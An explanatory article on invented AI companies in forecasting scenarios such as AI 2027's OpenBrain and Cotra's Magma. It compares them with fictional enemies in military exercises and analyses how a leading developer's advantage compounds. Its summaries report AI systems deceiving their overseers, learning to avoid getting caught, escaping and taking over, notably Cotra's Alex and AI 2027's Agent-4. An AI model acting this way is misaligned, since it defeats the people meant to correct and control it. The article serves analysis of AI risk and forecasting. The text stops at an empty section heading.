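# Invented AI companies in dated AI scenarios

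## Invented AI companies in published scenarios

People who forecast the development of advanced AI often write the forecast as a story about a company that builds it. Some use a real company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but many invent one. The best-known invented company is OpenBrain, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues introduced in *AI 2027* (2025) to "avoid singling out any one existing company". OpenBrain is working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the other companies to be "3–9 months behind OpenBrain".

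AI 2027 also invents a company, "DeepCent", to stand in for China's leading AI developer. A note lists DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba "and others" as Chinese companies with strong AGI projects, and explains that the scenario follows a fictional company to avoid picking one of them. The name combines DeepSeek and Tencent.

*AI 2027* is a dated scenario, a narrative forecast that ties events in AI development to particular months or years. OpenBrain and DeepCent are its stand-in companies, invented developers that take the place of real ones. The leader is the company with the most capable AI at a given time, including unreleased models. Its lead is the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability.

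### OpenBrain and DeepCent in the story

In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and focusing on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 is helping it improve its algorithms faster than its competitors. In mid-2026 DeepCent, short of chips because of American export controls, is about six months behind, and the Chinese government begins to bring the country's AI companies together around it. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenBrain moves on to Agent-3 and then, in September, to Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and has goals its makers did not intend. The company's safety team finds signs of this and asks the leadership to shelve the model, but DeepCent is now only two months behind and a pause could give China the lead. In October a whistleblower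 leaks the team's memo, and the US government puts its own people on a joint committee that oversees the company. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the Americans slow down and one in which they race.

DeepCent's main role in this plot is to be a close competitor. As Alexander summarises the story in *Introducing AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model and keeps "near-parity", and an arms race tempts both countries to cut corners on safety. The argument over Agent-4 would go very differently if DeepCent were two years behind.

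The other American AI companies are unnamed and appear as a group, the trailing companies. These are developers behind the leader but at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable AI at a given time. In July 2027 they release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, see that they are losing, and lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the President's backing.

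The fiction in AI 2027 covers the two leading developers and what they do next, while other companies keep their real names. The stolen weights sit on Nvidia servers, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the American chips, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon lead the spending on data centres. AI systems that misbehaved in the past are also named, as when the scenario mentions Google's Gemini telling a user to die. AI 2027 does not specify whether OpenBrain replaces one of the real American AI companies or competes alongside them.

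OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees in early 2026, an office in San Francisco, a contract with the Department of Defense and $35 billion in revenue in 2026. It has a written specification for how its models should behave, and a safety team that argues with management. Its chief executive, the President and China's General Secretary all have parts in the plot, but none has a name or a biography.

### Magma, 2022 to 2025

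Magma, an older invented company, is described in almost no detail. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, invented it for *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which she published in July 2022. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, in Cotra's account by greatly accelerating scientific and technical research. She considers what would happen if Magma soon built such a system, a model called Alex, using methods similar to those used in 2022 and taking no special precautions.

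Magma trains Alex with a process Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Alex attempts many kinds of work on a computer, people judge the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that AI companies race forward and do not stop short of building models that could defeat humanity if so inclined. The second is that the training method keeps working as the company scales it up. The third is that Magma's safety effort is naive, meaning that the company corrects bad behaviour it can see in ordinary use but is not especially alert to new kinds of danger, such as a model that behaves well only while someone can correct it.

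Cotra argues that a model that understands how people are training it will do best by getting high scores, sometimes by deceiving the person who gives them. Correcting the lies that Magma catches teaches Alex to avoid getting caught at least as readily as it teaches honesty. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, which moves faster than humans can follow. At that point the copies can take control, and Cotra thinks they probably have a motive to.

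Cotra does not specify who founded Magma, who runs it or how many chips it owns, and the argument does not depend on these details. The conclusion applies to any developer that satisfies the assumptions. A critic who thinks real companies would be less naive about safety is therefore disputing a stated premise, and does not need to argue about which company Magma resembles.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, borrowed Magma within weeks for a series on what he called nearcasting, which meant working through strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like the present one. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022), Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within about a year, using the training process Cotra described. But Karnofsky drops the assumption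 of naivety. His Magma takes the danger seriously, and he asks what the company could do about it. The options include giving the model more accurate feedback, using AI systems to check one another, and testing for misbehaviour the model might be hiding.

A later post in the series, *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (September 2022), is about when Magma should put its AI to use. Magma's own systems may cause a catastrophe if it moves too soon, but somebody less careful may cause one if it waits too long. Karnofsky also invents an international agency, called IAIA, that could set standards and monitor developers. He assumes that a careful company is at or near the front of the field and asks what it should do, without forecasting that there will be such a company.

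The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer reused the name Magma in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025), a plan for a "responsible AI developer". In his scenario, Magma is a frontier company that is free to act responsibly, while the companies around it are reckless. Clymer recommends that Magma keep up with its competitors at first, then shift its priorities toward safety as AI begins to accelerate research. The plan has three possible outcomes. Magma can develop AI systems trustworthy enough to take over safety research from humans, or help bring about a long coordinated pause. If neither is possible, it can give up its place at the frontier and use its remaining influence to warn others.

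The name Magma has been used for a company that is naive about safety, a careful company with a decision to make, and a responsible company among reckless ones. Magma is more a placeholder than a character, so each author can decide what kind of company it is.

### MoogleBook, OpenEye and Galvanic

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI takeover story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, begins at MoogleBook, an invented company whose name combines Google and Facebook. A MoogleBook researcher starts a fairly routine automated experiment, and the resulting model escapes. The company's role in the plot is to provide a large computing budget and an ordinary research culture, and the story then moves on from it. The story takes place in "20XX", so it is not strictly a dated scenario.

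Clymer also wrote a fictional story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, which appeared in February 2025, within weeks of his plan for Magma. The developer in the story is instead called OpenEye, and its models have names like U2 and U3. The change makes sense because a story about one company losing control of its AI needs a more specific setting than a plan that any careful company might adopt.

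Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include a story of this sort in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), about a company called Galvanic and its AI, Sable. They present the story as one of many possible routes to the same end, and their argument does not depend on its details. The name Galvanic does not allude to any real developer.

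### Placeholders, composites and disguises

Invented AI companies in published scenarios fall into three kinds. A placeholder is defined only by its role, such as "the first developer of transformative AI". A composite combines features of several real companies. A disguise is recognizable as one real company.

How a reader can check a scenario against events depends on whether its invented company is a placeholder, a composite or a disguise. Evidence about any company that meets the stated conditions is relevant to a claim about a placeholder. To check a composite, the reader has to look at several companies and decide which features came from each. A disguise can be checked against a single company, whether or not the author admits the disguise.

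Galvanic is a placeholder. Magma is mainly one too, although Cotra's assumptions about racing and safety generalise from how she saw the AI industry behaving. Judging by its name, MoogleBook is a composite. OpenEye comes nearest to a disguised real company because its name sounds like OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that the company is a portrait of it.

DeepCent is the clearest composite, because both its name and the note about it point to several companies. But Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate its six-month lag with a single Chinese company, DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They judge the true gap to be wider because OpenAI had presumably been working on o1 for many months.

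As the plot proceeds, DeepCent becomes more literally a composite. From mid-2026 the Chinese government sets up a way for the country's AI companies to share information. They start with ideas, and by the end of the year they are sharing model weights and splitting tasks across their data centres. Within about a year the best researchers have merged into a collective led by DeepCent. On the Chinese side, then, consolidation (the merging of several developers' staff, computing power or research into one project) happens within the story. The objection that no single Chinese company has all of DeepCent's strengths is fair for early 2026 but much weaker for 2027.

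AI 2027 calls OpenBrain fictional but never explicitly calls it a composite, and its parenthesis about the company, unlike its note on DeepCent, lists no real companies. When OpenBrain first appears, it is little more than a placeholder for the leading company, with everyone else some months behind. Many of the details added later come from OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. "Spec" is OpenAI's word for its document on model behaviour; AI 2027 itself notes that Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The scenario also describes OpenBrain's alignment team as the people working on the problems that OpenAI's Superalignment team was trying to solve. Other details come from elsewhere. The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", used for OpenBrain, is from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the second half of the company's name recalls Google Brain, a research group that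 Google has since merged into Google DeepMind.

These details make OpenBrain a composite that most resembles OpenAI. A reader could reasonably call it a placeholder based on the parenthesis alone, or a disguised OpenAI based only on the passages about the Spec.

| Company | Work | Year | Kind | Position in the field, or stated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoogleBook | Branwen's short story | 2022 | Composite | A large technology company |
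| Magma | Cotra's essay | 2022 | Mainly placeholder | Trains a transformative model, with naive safety efforts |
| Magma | Karnofsky's series | 2022 | Mainly placeholder | Expects to be able to build transformative AI within about a year |
| Magma | Clymer's plan | 2025 | Mainly placeholder | A responsible frontier developer among reckless ones |
| OpenEye | Clymer's takeover story | 2025 | Nearest to a disguise | Builds the AI that takes over |
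| OpenBrain | *AI 2027* | 2025 | Composite leaning toward OpenAI | Leader; others 3–9 months behind in late 2025 |
| DeepCent | *AI 2027* | 2025 | Composite | About six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, two months in autumn 2027 |
| Galvanic | Yudkowsky and Soares's book | 2025 | Placeholder | Builds the AI that takes over |

### How AI 2040 names its developers

The AI Futures Project, which invented OpenBrain, seems not to have invented a successor to it for *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, described the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his description, the companies that train AI in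 the early 2030s are existing ones, such as Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

That is one contributor's paraphrase, and it does not show that Anthropic or DeepSeek has its own part in the scenario. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy column produced with the help of AI, retells the scenario at greater length, chapter by chapter, and refers to developers by role. In one branch "the leading US lab" reluctantly pauses, and in another the government merges the major American labs into a single project. Neither account mentions an invented company. *AI 2040* therefore probably uses real names and generic descriptions, though two secondhand accounts cannot rule out an invented one somewhere in its ninety pages.

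The plot of Plan A may help explain why OpenBrain is absent from its main story. Almost all AI research becomes visible to everyone, and in Hamamoto's retelling dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier as a result. A story with dozens of near-equals has much less use for a company like OpenBrain. However, Plan A also sketches branches in which the United States races ahead or slows down only briefly, and for the later events of those branches it refers readers to the two endings of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is still in front.

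## Why authors invent a company

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in half a sentence that they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out any existing company. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the team hoped to make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people arguing about specifics. He does not discuss why the company is fictional.

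"Singling out" could mean blaming a company. In the story, OpenBrain keeps the public uninformed because its models are skilled at AI research, and it later trains an AI that turns against it. A real company would resent a detailed story in which it did this two years from now. The phrase could also mean predicting which company would be ahead in 2027, which nobody knew in April 2025.

The rest of the scenario suggests that blame mattered more than uncertainty about which company would lead, because the team was specific about other things it was unsure of. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration that begins once AI does most AI research) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, and that other members' medians were later still. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year,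 and because it would have been "annoying to change". The scenario also gives exact figures for OpenBrain's data centres: computing power equal to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, $100 billion spent so far and 2 gigawatts of electricity. Uncertainty about the leader may still have played some part, because the timing is central to the team's message in a way that the company's name is not.

A reader of Alexander's post might also infer a different motive. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 in what Alexander calls a "dramatic split", and another team member, Jonas Vollmer, works for an investment firm that backed Anthropic early. If the scenario had named OpenAI as the company that loses control of its AI, or Anthropic as the one that wins the race, people would have asked about these ties. Alexander mentions them only to introduce the team, so any link between them and the invented name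 is a guess.

Some readers have worked out a forecasting reason. In a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a reader who signs as S.K. points out that the story would make just as much sense if OpenBrain turned out to be a company other than OpenAI. S.K. makes the same point about China, where the leading company might turn out to be Moonshot, with its model Kimi K2. The authors could not have known this in advance, but the government would still merge the other companies' teams with Moonshot. A commenter on *AGI probably not 2027* also thinks that treating OpenBrain as an alias for OpenAI is a misreading, though an easy one for casual readers to make.

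### What a stand-in does to the odds

S.K.'s point is really about probability, and a small example makes it precise. All of its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose four companies, A to D, have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent chances of leading when a story's events are due, and the story has a 10 percent chance of coming true whoever leads. An author who names Company A, the favourite, is right only if A leads and the story happens, a chance of 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 percent. If the author uses a stand-in company instead, the story can happen to any of the four, so the chance of being right is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, or 10 percent.

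Naming even the company most likely to lead cuts a forecast's chance of being right by more than half, although the plot doesn't depend on which company it is. If an author names Company A and Company B leads instead, the forecast is false even if everything else happens on schedule.

The stand-in does better only because the author claims less. This is right if the author has no view about how the leader's identity would affect events. But suppose the story is much more likely at some companies than at others, perhaps because their security is worse or their managers are in more of a hurry. Say its chance is 16 percent if A leads, 8 percent if B leads, and 4 percent if C or D leads.

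| Company | Chance of leading | Story's chance if it leads (equal case) | Adds to total | Story's chance if it leads (unequal case) | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 4% | 16% | 6.4% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% | 8% | 2.4% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0.8% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% | | 10% |

The total is still 10 percent. A reader who knows only that the story has a 10 percent chance of happening to "OpenBrain" cannot tell the equal case from the unequal one, where the chance is four times as high under A as under C or D. The difference matters when news arrives that one company has pulled ahead. In the unequal case, the reader should lower the estimate to 4 percent if that company is C and raise it to 16 percent if it is A. In the equal case, the estimate should stay at 10 percent either way.

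An invented company also helps the author less in the unequal case, because naming Company A now keeps 6.4 of the 10 points, up from 4. The forecasting argument for inventing a company weakens as the story depends more on the character of the most likely leader.

Another, simpler way to get the full 10 percent is to name Company A, state that the story would go the same way at B, C or D, and ask readers to judge it on that basis. An invented name adds a reminder on every page, which may help a good deal in a long scenario whose readers will have forgotten the disclaimer by the second chapter.

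### Arguments about any company at all

None of this explains Magma. Cotra wanted to isolate the question of how likely an AI takeover is, not to predict which company would build transformative AI or describe the most likely way it would happen. In her experience, people who start out discussing that question end up discussing how society would react to warning signs, or whether anyone would build something so dangerous. She puts both topics aside by assuming that Magma races ahead and takes only basic precautions. She makes these assumptions "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point, and leaves it to Karnofsky's later posts to relax them.

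If Cotra had written about a real company such as DeepMind, readers would have drawn on what they knew about its safety team and its founders' public statements, and the discussion would have returned to the topics she was trying to avoid.

The argument depends on two things, the first of which is the training method. Alex learns to predict data such as text and video, then to imitate what people do on a computer, and only then trains on human feedback. Cotra picked this method because it combined techniques that developers were already using. She thought a team with enough computing power and money could have started right away without inventing anything fundamentally new. Her conclusion therefore applies to any developer that scales up ordinary methods, as the leading ones were broadly doing in 2022.

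Magma is also under ordinary commercial pressure. It needs a product that customers and politicians will accept, so it works hard on the faults they would notice, such as prejudiced remarks or an AI that deletes somebody's entire codebase. Cotra expects this work to succeed. But these fixes make the model ready for sale without reducing the risk of takeover, so a company can be conscientious by normal standards and still end up in disaster. If Magma catches Alex attempting something alarming, the easy response is to penalise that behaviour and carry on. Shutting Alex down for good would be very expensive, and unless Magma has a huge lead, somebody else would probably deploy a similar system anyway.

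Cotra concludes that takeover is more likely than not if her assumptions hold. Because this probability is conditional, applying it to a real company also requires an estimate of how likely that company is to meet the conditions, which thinking about Magma can't provide. Cotra suspects that the racing assumption may prove accurate, because anyone able to build such powerful systems will feel pressure to do so before others. In that case, she thinks the assumption about naive safety could also become accurate in effect. But she offers these views as impressions, and testing them requires looking at what actual companies do.

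The set-up also leaves things out. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run, keeps it in the lab until deployment, and then releases it into a world that earlier AI systems have barely changed. Alex keeps learning after its release but acquires most of its abilities in the lab. Cotra calls the scenario "very unlikely" in this exact form. She expected slower progress, with more specialised models that acquire most of their abilities through years of real use. She thinks her conclusions mostly hold in more realistic versions, with one possible exception. If other models nearly as capable as Alex exist when it arrives, people might be able to use them to supervise it, though she doubts that this would be straightforward. A story about one company with one model excludes this possibility, which in the real industry depends partly on how far behind the other developers are.

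Clymer's plan for Magma assumes that the company's only objective is to reduce the risk that AI systems, or people using them, take over. No real company has to match this description, and one with investors and customers would find it difficult to do so.

The benefit is clearest in the plan's least comfortable advice, Clymer's recommendation that Magma develop more capable AI about as fast as it can until AI makes its software research roughly three times faster. Until then, Magma should accept only slight delays for safety and spend most of its safety budget on preparing for later. This would sound self-serving from a real company, since its investors would want the same thing. Magma does not care about profit, so a reader can consider the argument on its merits, which is that going faster does little harm early on and much more harm later, when the systems are more dangerous.

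The plan is not evidence that a real developer following the same advice can be trusted. A company that races early for the money would look exactly like Magma for the first few years. The difference would show only later, when Magma might have to join a pause or give up its place at the frontier. Clymer stipulates that Magma would be willing to do either. His critics can therefore accept all of his reasoning and still deny that it applies to any company they know of.

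### Invented countries in military exercises

Armies face the same choice when they pick an enemy for a training exercise, and they have explained their reasoning much more fully than Kokotajlo and colleagues did. Dunn (2020), an intelligence specialist at the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, describes two sets of manuals for the soldiers who play the enemy. One set describes a composite opponent that matches no particular country, which Army analysts built from the best tactics of states and armed groups around the world. The other covers Russia, North Korea, China and Iran, with a manual for each.

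Dunn supports using a composite because it captures the best tactics in use anywhere and can test every task that a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, may have to carry out. No single real opponent has had the equipment, organisation and tactics to test them all. The country manuals are for cases where success depends on knowing a particular enemy, such as rehearsing a specific mission.

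The composite's surroundings are also invented. Since 2011 the Army has set exercises in the Decisive Action Training Environment, a fictional world that began with five countries in one region. By 2025 it had 24 countries in four regions, laid over real terrain so that soldiers can keep using real maps (Dunn, *The Army's Training Environment*, 2025).

Soldiers often ask why they cannot just train against the enemy they are most likely to fight. In *Setting the Training Conditions to Win in a Complex World*, Violand (2015) answers with a comparison to American football. A team may think it is most likely to face the New England Patriots in the Super Bowl, but it would be foolish to prepare only for them, because another team could knock it out first. Instead, it practises blocking and tackling before the season, then studies each week's opponent. The argument about Company A is similar, since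 preparing for the most likely opponent wastes effort if that opponent never appears.

Matteo, writing for Army trainers, describes a Japanese naval wargame of May 1942 in which officers tested a plan that worked only if the Americans reacted exactly as predicted. Trainees who think they already understand an enemy may be more likely to make that kind of mistake.

Violand notes that made-up names also have a practical benefit, because they allow the Army to train without using classified material. Dunn adds that the fictional world can be released publicly, which has attracted allies. Australia uses it across all its armed services, and in 2023 it was the setting for Talisman Sabre, an exercise in Australia with more than 30,000 participants. An AI scenario written from public information contains no secrets, so it does not need made-up names to protect them.

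As with OpenBrain, outsiders have suggested a less official motive. The National Interest's *A Dirty Little Secret* asserts that the Army wants to prepare for war against particular countries without announcing it. The fictional world lends this some support. Matteo writes that a trainer can cast any of five Pacific countries as friend, enemy or neutral, but then describes one of them, Olvana, as having the region's largest military, making sweeping claims in the South China Sea and building artificial islands there. Dunn lists Olvana as the "pacing challenge" in the Indo-Pacific, the Pentagon's usual phrase for China. Olvana is therefore a thinly disguised China, even though it belongs to a system that the Army set up to avoid training against one particular enemy.

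The U.S. Army trains for real places instead of invented ones when it knows where its units will deploy. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, its training centres prepared units for those two countries. The Army's *Decisive Action Training Environment* contrasts its invented setting with exercises built around "a known deployment location".

NATO has moved further toward real names. Its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which designs the alliance's large exercises, began with settings such as Skolkan, named after an imaginary Scandinavian power as strong as NATO. The invented settings were detailed. A complete setting and scenario can run to 7,500 pages, with more than a hundred biographies of key figures and 7,800 targets, according to *360-degree Scenario Design and Development* (Baur, 2024).

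In 2023 the centre retired the last of these named settings. In *The Joint Warfare Centre's 360° Multi-Domain Setting*, Moteka (2023) promised that scenarios from 2024 onward would still be fictitious but mirror reality "as closely as feasible and permissible". The word "permissible" suggests that diplomacy still limited how realistic they could be. When NATO held the exercise Steadfast Defender in 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, officials told the U.S. Department of War that the attacker was fictitious and that NATO exercises "are not directed against any country".

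The centre's commander, Ruprecht von Butler, told a conference that by June 2026 NATO had stopped using names like "Country A" in its wargames and participants just said "Russia" (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*). An imaginary opponent would make little sense because the exercises draw on real war plans and are meant to deter Russia from attacking a member of the alliance.

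The military comparison supports Magma better than it supports OpenBrain. Cotra and Clymer, like the designers of a general exercise, want lessons that apply whichever company or opponent is involved. *AI 2027* is a forecast, and one of Dunn's reasons for using a composite does not apply to forecasts. Her analysts combine the best tactics of many forces to produce an opponent harder to beat than any real one, because a brigade that can cope with it should also cope with the weaker armies that exist. The exercise is still useful if no real army matches the composite, but it counts against the forecast if no AI company turns out to have OpenBrain's combination of strengths.

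The reasons for switching to real names apply more directly to AI scenarios. A government deciding how to respond to one developer's security failures, or a company planning for a rival it can already identify, is in roughly the position of a military unit that has received its deployment orders. Each needs to know about that specific developer, including how it differs from the others.

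## The case for a single leading company

OpenBrain's lead is a forecast separate from the choice to invent a company, and it needs its own argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have invented three American developers and kept them level throughout 2027, and the reasons for using fictional names would have been just as good. The forecast could turn out wrong even if inventing the company was sensible.

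### How far ahead OpenBrain is

OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals starts at 3 to 9 months. Its advantage in computing power is less striking. By August 2027 it uses 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. American companies together, including OpenBrain, use 70 percent, China uses 10 percent, and everyone else uses the remaining 20 percent.

In the main text of *AI 2027*, almost all of China's computing power works for DeepCent. A footnote gives the share as about three quarters, with 60 percent of the national total in one guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant and 15 percent doing less sensitive work elsewhere.

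OpenBrain has more computing power than any other company, but less than a third of the American total. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates companies' shares of computing power at the end of 2027, assuming for illustration that OpenAI is the leader. The estimates are 20 percent for OpenAI, 16 for Google, 12 for xAI, 11 for Anthropic, 6 for Meta and 12 for AGI development in China.

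Dean expected computing power to concentrate in several companies. OpenAI's share would rise from about 5 percent at the end of 2024, Anthropic's would rise from 4 percent to 11, and the share used by Google's AGI work, which Dean estimated was already slightly larger than OpenAI's in 2024, would rise from 6 percent to 16. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic are both adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, which fits Dean's expectation.

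On these numbers, OpenBrain's lead has to come from starting earlier and from how it uses its chips, because it cannot win just by having more of them.

### How the lead compounds

The argument for a lasting lead depends on the research multiplier, which is how many times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of the same computing power. Under the definition in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a company that gets as far in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it has a multiplier of 5.

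The multiplier covers all of research, including waiting for experiments to finish, so it is much lower than one might expect from the AI's speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI better than any human programmer would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to run experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

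OpenBrain uses each model to speed up the research that produces the next one, so each new model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. A company that starts six months before its rivals will also reach each later stage six months before them, but by then six months of work will produce far more research.

In *AI 2027* the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June. In July the trailing American companies release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind. The table below shows how much progress OpenBrain makes in those six months, assuming that each multiplier holds until the next one.

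| Period in 2027 | Calendar months | Research multiplier | Ordinary months of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| March to May | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| June | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 6 | | 28 |

An ordinary month here is the progress OpenBrain's staff would make in a month without AI. A rival that stayed exactly six months behind OpenBrain would lack the progress OpenBrain had made in the previous six months. That gap would be 9 ordinary months in July 2026, about 28 in July 2027 and 103 in October 2027. It grows because the multiplier rises from 1.5 in the first half of 2026 to 25 in August 2027 and 50 in September.

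Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the first six months of 2027. Averaging the two halves gives about 17 months of normal progress in that period.

Eli Lifland explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP in August 2026 that a multiplier compares a company using AI with the same company, at the same moment, without it. This is a more serious complication because a month of research without AI yields less as researchers use up the easy discoveries. In Lifland's example, an AI that speeds up research a million times would still achieve very little if algorithms were already close to the limits of efficiency. The 28 months are therefore months of work by people without AI, starting from where OpenBrain stood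 in January 2027, and may produce a smaller improvement than the 28 months before the scenario came out.

Whether the gap in capability grows depends on whether research effort rises faster than the difficulty of further progress. In the team's newer model, as Lifland described it, better software improves an AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency (roughly, the capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power) multiplies research effort by 10 to the power M. But each further tenfold gain also requires the company to multiply its accumulated research by 10 to the power β.

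If M = 2 and β = 1, for example, and computing power stays constant, effort rises a hundredfold at each step while the research required rises only tenfold. Each step therefore takes a tenth as long as the one before. Every step takes the same time if M equals β, and each takes longer than the last if M is smaller than β.

A constant six-month lead over a rival produces a growing gap in capability only while progress is accelerating, which happens when M is greater than β. The leader's software efficiency then becomes an increasing multiple of the rival's. If M equals β, the multiple stays the same. If M is less than β, the rival catches up in capability while remaining six months behind.

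*Takeoff Forecast* shows how much acceleration the team expected. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, estimates how long people would need to reach each further milestone without AI help, and then estimates how much AI would shorten that time.

| Milestone | Research multiplier | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Median date | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
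| Superhuman coder | 5 | About 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The work between milestones grows about fivefold each time, and the multiplier rises roughly enough to compensate. On the median dates, the three steps take four, four and five months, so a rival six months behind would stay one or two milestones behind, though each milestone represents more research than the last. In the race ending, the steps shorten sharply, from five months to three months to one.

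These figures are also very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for how long the last step would take without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* updated the forecast and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. A significant reason was that the team had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before then. OpenBrain's multipliers of 2 and 3 before March 2027 come from the earlier, more optimistic view.

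### When rivals fall further behind

Compounding adds months to a lead only if something prevents rivals from getting the same acceleration. Otherwise, a rival that gets OpenBrain's January coder in July can use it just as OpenBrain did. Its multiplier would be 3 from July, 4 from September and 10 from December, and it would reach OpenBrain's July position the following January, still six months behind.

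Computing power could keep one company ahead. Once AI does most of the thinking, a company's research is limited mainly by how many experiments it can run. In Dean's forecast, the leading company raises the share of its computing power that it uses for experiments from 4 percent in 2024 to 35 percent by the end of 2027. A rival with equally good AI but half the chips would progress more slowly. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own use, so competitors cannot pay for access to its best AI researchers.

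Other factors narrow the gap between the companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A rival that knows an idea works can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Competitors can also study any model OpenBrain releases.

DeepCent is the clearest test within the story, because the stolen Agent-2 gives it a very good model that it did not have to develop. Even so, by August it is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. It is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 to OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was also 10 two months earlier. In the race ending, DeepCent's lag grows to three months by November.

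In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind it in late 2025 and about six months behind in July 2027, so their lag does not clearly grow. The July figure may be too high, because it compares the rivals' released systems with a model OpenBrain was using internally, and the rivals could have better unreleased models. The scenario mostly gives OpenBrain a steady lead over these rivals, and that lead becomes more valuable.

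### Lifland on the number of companies

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland whether the scenario had one dominant American company only because one is easier to follow, and why the team had put it so clearly ahead. Lifland explained the choice by how the scenario was written, not by the compounding argument. He recalled that OpenAI was probably ahead when the team started writing in early 2024, and that their default was to predict little change. Closer to publication, the gap between the companies seemed to be narrowing, but the team left the lead alone because changing it would have affected the whole story.

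Lifland said the team now considers a close race more likely and could probably have foreseen this. OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it started using much more computing power before the others did. If computing power was not going to be very concentrated, the race was likely to be close. The team had good reason to expect this from its own published numbers. Dean's supplement, which came out with the scenario, had OpenAI on 20 percent and Google on 16.

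This admission weakens OpenBrain's lead as a forecast, but compounding can partly make up for that. At a multiplier of 50, a company that is one month ahead at the end of September 2027 has done 50 ordinary months of research that its rival has not. That is more than the six-month lead amounted to in July. One company could therefore be clearly ahead in capability with a lead of only a month, provided that progress accelerates this much and nobody copies the leader's discoveries within that month.

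The plot would still change, because a company one month ahead has only a month to spare to stop and check whether its AI is safe. Lifland expects companies in a close race would trust one another less and race each other as well as China.

He also expects a smaller gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can see. In the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March 2027 but releases nothing based on it until July, when Agent-3-mini surprises most people. If a competitor were only a month behind, OpenBrain would lose business by waiting that long.

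Lifland thinks a close race might make it harder for one group to gain too much power. Several companies would each control the written principles for their own AI and could check one another. Some of the AIs might be aligned (pursuing the goals their makers intended) and others not. AIs from different American companies might also compete or strike bargains, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. Steven Veld, a junior researcher who worked with the team, has written a scenario along these lines.

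Government favouritism could still produce a single leader from a close race. Lifland suggested on AXRP that if officials had a favourite company, used its AI all the time and listened to its chief executive, that company could "probably just crush their competitors" even with similar technology.

### Companies that merge during the story

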